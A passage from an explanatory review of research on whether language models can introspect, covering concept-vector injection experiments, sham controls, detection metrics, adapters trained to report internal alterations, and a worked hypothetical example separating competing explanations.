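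Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, call this the "planning" hypothesis. They point to earlier evidence that Claude models plan rhymes. When a line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the next line. In their pilot tests on an untrained model, detections were much rarer when the prompt asked for a one-word answer. The hypothesis predicts this, because a one-word answer of "yes" can't include the concept. But rewording the prompt can also change how likely a model is to say "yes" for other reasons.

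Lindsey's follow-up prompt, which let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, hardly changed the success rate. A stronger test would be to ask about a specific concept other than the injected one. If the injection makes the model more likely to talk about bread and the question is about oceans, the model should tend to answer "no", because "yes" would commit it to the wrong subject. Sridharan compared matching and mismatched words in this way and found no significant preference in 14 open models. However, those models may not have been detecting anything, and nobody has published the same comparison for Opus 4.1.

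### Controls for damage and for visible text

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* brings together controls that earlier experiments mostly used separately. The experiment gives a model an ordinary benchmark question, alters one part of its computation, for example by scaling an activation, and asks whether anything changed. Each altered run has a matching "sham" run with no alteration. If $H$ is the share of "yes" answers on altered runs and $F$ the share on sham runs, the score is

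$$d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. A model that says "yes" equally often in both conditions scores zero. The paper also reports the AUROC, the chance that an altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5.

For the second control, the experimenter perturbs the same place in a random direction. Vectors of equal length can disturb the model's output by different amounts, so the experimenter adjusts the strength until the random perturbation disturbs the output as much as the real alteration does. For the third, an unaltered copy of the model reads only the visible text and answers the same questions about the altered run. If the copy does equally well, a reader could have inferred everything in the report from that text.

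None of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters did better than chance at detecting alterations. In an experiment on two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC was about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs. Two further checks show that the signal was present and the procedure was sensitive enough to detect it. A linear probe detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the same two models. A Qwen model fine-tuned to report alterations was right on all 100 altered and 100 sham trials, with directions it had not seen in training.

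In the two-model experiment, the paper puts the advantage over guessing at less than 0.15 percentage points. A bound this tight implies that the answers to the altered and sham runs matched in about 99% of pairs, since answers that varied at random would have left far more uncertainty. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about shifts too small to change an answer. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration (AUROC 0.647). Contraction would also lower a model's confidence, so this isn't clear evidence of access.

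*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* acknowledges that it only partly achieved its design. Matching by damage worked for one model and overshot for another, while the other six received random vectors of length one. The design called for three outside observers, but the study used only the weakest, omitting a stronger model and a trained classifier. These shortcomings can't explain a result at chance, but they would have mattered if a model had succeeded. The result concerns general alterations to the computation, so it doesn't directly contradict experiments that use concept vectors and prompts that explain introspection at length.

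The design includes a useful way to tell access from damage. Let $D$ measure how much the alteration changes the model's next-token probabilities, and let $m$ be the rate of "yes" on altered runs minus the rate on sham runs. The experimenter weakens the alteration step by step and estimates what $m$ would be as $D$ approaches zero:

$$m_0=\lim_{D\to 0^+} m(D), \qquad \lambda = 1-\frac{m_0}{\bar m}$$

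$\bar m$ is the average margin, and $\lambda$ is the share of that margin that depends on disturbing the output. If the average margin were 40 percentage points and 10 remained at the limit, $\lambda$ would be 75%. A model that still detected alterations that had no measurable effect on its output could not be relying on damage to the output.

An alteration that is still active while the model reads the question can also change how the model understands it. Switching the alteration off before the question removes that possibility. The paper compared the two conditions in two models and found chance performance in both, but it had only 10 or 12 complete pairs per model in each condition.

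In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad reversed the usual procedure by keeping the intervention fixed and changing the examples in the prompt. The interventions targeted states resembling emotions. If a report depends mainly on the internal state, examples from a different intervention should make little difference. In three open models, such examples shifted the reports towards the answers associated with the other intervention. Explicitly tying the question to the mechanism reduced this effect. A model can therefore score well because the examples in its prompt teach it what to answer, even when the experimenter has altered its state.

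### Comparing the computations behind a choice and a report

Researchers can also fine-tune a habit into a model, then compare how the model makes choices with how it describes them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues on Qwen3 models. They trained the models to make choices for 100 imaginary characters with hidden preference weights. They then used each model's choices to estimate the weights it had used, and asked it in a separate conversation what those weights were.

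The training did not reward accurate reports, and they appeared much later than good choices did. After 1,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of the adapter layer by layer and found that the later version stored the preferences five or six layers earlier in the network. They suggest that the model can describe preferences only if those preferences are available before the layers that put things into words. An experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model supports this. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made its reports more accurate than training all of them did.

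They then looked for a sign of accurate reporting that doesn't require reading the reports. They trained small adapters for new characters on top of the early and late versions, keeping 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to the choices and how much it contributed to the reports. They did this by gradually switching the adapter on and attributing the change in the predictions to its parts. If $a$ lists the contributions to choices and $r$ lists the contributions to reports, their similarity is

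$$\frac{a\cdot r}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

The average was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. The results of a direct intervention were consistent with these estimates. The researchers ranked the adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task and switched on only the top few for the other task. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

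The measure distinguishes groups of models better than it classifies single models. The standard deviations were 0.26 for the accurate models and 0.10 for the inaccurate ones, so if the scores followed normal curves, a cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify about 31% of the accurate models and 10% of the inaccurate ones. All the accurate models were built on the late version and all the inaccurate ones on the early version, so other differences between the versions may explain part of the difference in scores.

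High similarity can't rule out a common cause either. In the gambling example, the same part of the adapter produces both the gamble and the word "bold". That part would matter equally for both tasks, so the similarity would be close to 1 even though the report bypasses the disposition. The test can detect a report that comes from separately stored knowledge, but showing that the report uses the decision process would require changing something between the common cause and the choice. Atkinson and colleagues also mention the opposite case, a "correct confabulator" whose reports are accurate but come from an unrelated mechanism.

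### What training to report can show

Training can make detection very reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to train seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report injections. The best, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named the concept in 71.2% of trials, with no false positives. Before training, it detected 7.9%.

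They had expected this to be learnable from a standard result in statistics. Suppose that normal activations vary around an average $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The best detector for a known vector $v$ then computes

$$s=v^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

and reports an injection when $s$ is high enough. If activations vary equally in every direction, $s$ is proportional to the dot product of $v$ and the deviation from normal. In the toy model, injecting bread and urging the model to talk about vinegar caused deviations of $(6,-2,0)$ and $(2,6,0)$, which have the same length. For the bread vector $(3,-1,0)$, the dot products are 20 and 0. A trained detector can therefore tell apart two cases that a detector based on distance confuses.

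The trained models behaved in this way. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made further vectors by other methods and gave them all the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected 64–96% of the vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but at most 9% of the others. It also correctly denied an injection on 94% of trials with random noise, but an eighth of the injection training examples had contained noise, with a denial as the correct answer. The noise result shows that a model can learn to ignore noise, but is little evidence about how untrained models detect injections.

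In Gemma, the changes caused by different concepts turned towards one shared direction. Their average cosine similarity to that direction rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. For new concepts, a single linear formula with a constant term predicted final changes that had a similarity of 0.85 to the actual ones. The paper reports only 0.31 for a constant guess, which is odd because the best constant guess should be the shared direction and score about 0.75.

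Adding the predicted change directly at the last layer gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 from an ordinary injection. Adding the original concept vector there gave 0.326, slightly less than the 0.348 with no injection. For "anger", the predicted change strongly raised the score of "Yes" and lowered that of "No". Finding a push towards "yes" near the output therefore doesn't show that the model detected nothing, because such a push can be the last step of a process that detects injections. To separate the explanations, it is important to test whether the same push appears when the model is asked about something else.

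Thompson and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to detect injected vectors for 300 concepts. They injected the vectors at normal strength, only over the prompt, and varied the answers so that "east" might mean an injection and "west" none. The trained model detected 50 new concepts without error. To check for a general bias toward "yes", they also asked unrelated yes-or-no questions. Lower-rank adapters tended to give more wrong "yes" answers to these when a vector was present, so training on detection can also teach that bias. The researchers kept the rank-64 adapter, which showed the least bias.

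With an adapter trained only to detect injections, the model named 2.6% of new concepts, up from none before training. With a second adapter, trained on both detection and naming, it named 84.6%. This supports the view that detection and naming are separate abilities. Neither adapter significantly changed how well the model could strengthen a concept in its activations when told to think about it.

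Thompson and colleagues also asked for properties of the injected concept rather than its name. The model trained only on detection called popes, husbands and drunkards "living", but also concrete, symbols and spears. The model trained on naming gave the same answers, except that it said "Popes" when the concept was popes. The test is small, but it suggests that a model can learn to turn a vector into a word without being able to use the concept in a further step. They conclude that these abilities may have little to do with a model's representation of itself. But training on one-word answers may have made the model worse at unfamiliar questions, so its failure to transfer is weaker evidence than success would have been.

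A signal that represented the model's own condition might also help the model correct itself. In tests by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, models trained to detect injections were 4 to 25 percentage points more likely than untrained models to give a wrong answer when steered towards it. This is partly because the untrained models often produced nonsense under strong steering, which didn't count as the targeted answer. Even so, being able to report an injection did not protect the models from it.

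Training on labelled reports mainly shows that a model contains enough information to learn the task. The same applies to *Introspection Adapters*, in which Shenoy, Yang and colleagues implanted known behaviours in copies of a model and used those copies to train one adapter that makes differently fine-tuned models state what they have learned. The adapter may supply the ability to read the traces of fine-tuning, so the models need not have had that ability before.

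Training is a more informative test when the labels differ from the truth about the model. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the explanations often fitted the model's current behaviour better than the behaviour the labels described. Imitating the labels can't explain this result, which occurred only while the labels stayed close enough to what the model was doing.

### The words behind the vector

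All these tests also depend on how researchers make the concept vectors. Lindsey subtracted the average activation for 100 baseline words. With a different set of words, every vector changes by the same amount:

$$v'_c = v_c + (\mu_B-\mu_{B'})$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\mu_{B'}$ are the averages for the old and new sets. It is an open question how far the published results depend on this choice.

If both sets are random samples from the same kind of words, the effect should be small. An average over 100 words has a sampling error of about a tenth of the typical distance between a word's activation and the overall average, so two such averages differ by about 14% of that distance. But adding more words doesn't shrink a systematic difference between the sets. If the baseline consists of household objects, vectors for emotions and verbs will share a component that means roughly "not a household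 object", and a detector could respond to that component without identifying any particular concept.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa used 152 supposedly neutral words for their baseline, mostly everyday objects, foods and features of the landscape. The list includes garlic and tree, which Gemma 3 27B nearly always detected in the work by Macar's team, and silk and mirror, which it never detected. Thompson and colleagues drew their baseline words at random from the same pool as their concepts and still got perfect detection, so trained detection doesn't require a mismatch between baseline words and concepts. A researcher could test untrained models by rebuilding the vectors with another baseline and checking whether the same concepts remain easy to detect, or by injecting only the difference between the two baselines, $\mu_B-\mu_{B'}$.

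### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what five explanations of a "yes" predict. In the observer test, an outsider sees the text and the model's answers to unrelated questions, and tries to tell which trials had an injection. In the last test, a researcher restores the normal values of the components thought to produce the report.

| Test | General push towards "yes" | Contraction | Urge to mention the concept | Anomaly detector | Access to content and source |
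|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Was this a control trial?" | Moves towards "yes" | Moves towards zero, as factual answers do | Moves towards "no" if an explanation can follow | Moves towards "no", beyond any factual shift | Moves towards "no", beyond any factual shift |
| Question names the wrong concept | As many "yes" answers as for the right one | As many as for the right one | Fewer | As many as for the right one | Far fewer |
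| Text pushes a concept, no injection | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Reports an injection | Reports an injection | Attributes the concept to the text |
| Injection stops before the question | Smaller shift on all questions | Smaller shift on all questions | Continues if a trace remains | Continues if the detector reads the trace | Continues, with the right time or place |
| Random vector of equal size | Either direction, near zero on average | Some shift on all questions | No report | Report if the detector covers that direction | Report without a name |
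| Outside observer | Does as well as the model | Does as well | Does as well | Does worse | Does worse |
| Proposed mechanism restored to normal | All answers return together | All answers return together | "Yes" and the concept's name disappear together | "Yes" disappears, but the name can remain | "Yes" disappears, and patching in another state changes the description |

No single test separates all five explanations. For example, asking about the wrong concept gives the same result for a push, a contraction and an anomaly detector. Failure to report a random vector counts against an anomaly detector only if the test is repeated with vectors that do equal damage.

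The gate circuit has no separate column because it is one way to build an anomaly detector, and only the last test examines it directly. Zou and colleagues argue that their patching of gate and router heads adds evidence for a causal link between altered activations and reports. Any of the five explanations could involve a stored state, so stopping the injection early shows how its influence reaches the answer but not how the model interprets it.

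The single-vector account of fine-tuned habits needs different tests, such as holding the disposition at its normal value or asking the model about other AI systems.

### Reading an invented set of results

Suppose a model gives these yes–no logit differences when an experimenter injects "bread". The last column shows the differences that a general output shift would produce.

| Question | No injection | Bread injected | Predicted by an output shift |
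|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you detect an injected thought?" | −4 | +2 | −3.6 |
| "Was this a control trial?" | +3 | −1 | +2.7 |
| "Is the Earth flat?" | −10 | −9 | −9 |
| "Is the Earth round?" | +10 | +9 | +9 |

The prediction comes from the two factual questions. If injection changes every difference $L_0$ to $\kappa L_0+c$, then $-10\kappa+c=-9$ and $10\kappa+c=9$, which gives $\kappa=0.9$ and $c=0$. The injection therefore shrinks the differences slightly and adds no constant shift. But the detection answer is 5.6 logits above the prediction, and the control-trial answer is 3.7 below it. Both deviations are toward the correct answer, so an output shift common to all questions can't explain them.

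Next, the experimenter asks whether the model detects a thought about oceans. The difference is +2.1 with the oceans vector injected and +1.9 with the bread vector, so the model evidently doesn't use the vector's content to answer. On the original detection question, a random vector gives +1.5 when it is long enough to disturb the factual answers as much as the bread vector does. The model therefore responds to disturbances that carry no concept, which we wouldn't expect if its reports came from an urge to mention a concept. A random vector only as long as the bread vector gives −3.7, so a test at that length alone could wrongly suggest that only concepts trigger a report.

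When the experimenter stops the injection before asking the question, the difference is +0.5 and the factual answers are normal, so a trace of the injection must still affect the detection answer specifically. Restoring a set of gates lowers the difference to −3.5, but the model still names bread in 60% of trials when the experimenter writes the claim of detection for it. Finally, the experimenter injects nothing but adds a page of text telling the model to be obsessed with sushi. Given a choice between an injection, a manipulative prompt and nothing unusual, the model chooses the injection in 70 of 100 trials.

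Together, these results suggest that the model has an anomaly detector that works through the gates and carries little information about an anomaly's content or source. The model's report that something unusual has happened is accurate, but its claim that someone injected a thought comes from the experimenter's description of the test.

Even if the model had instead blamed the prompt in 90 of the 100 sushi trials, this wouldn't show that it knew where its thoughts came from, because it could have recognised those trials by reading the page about sushi. A better test would include such a page in every trial and inject a vector in half of them. The other half would use a more forceful page, so that the total disturbance is about equal. A separate set of trials would have to pair each kind of page with an injection equally often, so that the model couldn't use the wording as a clue. To still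 identify the injections, the model would need information about the source of the disturbance, or at least its direction, and not just its size.
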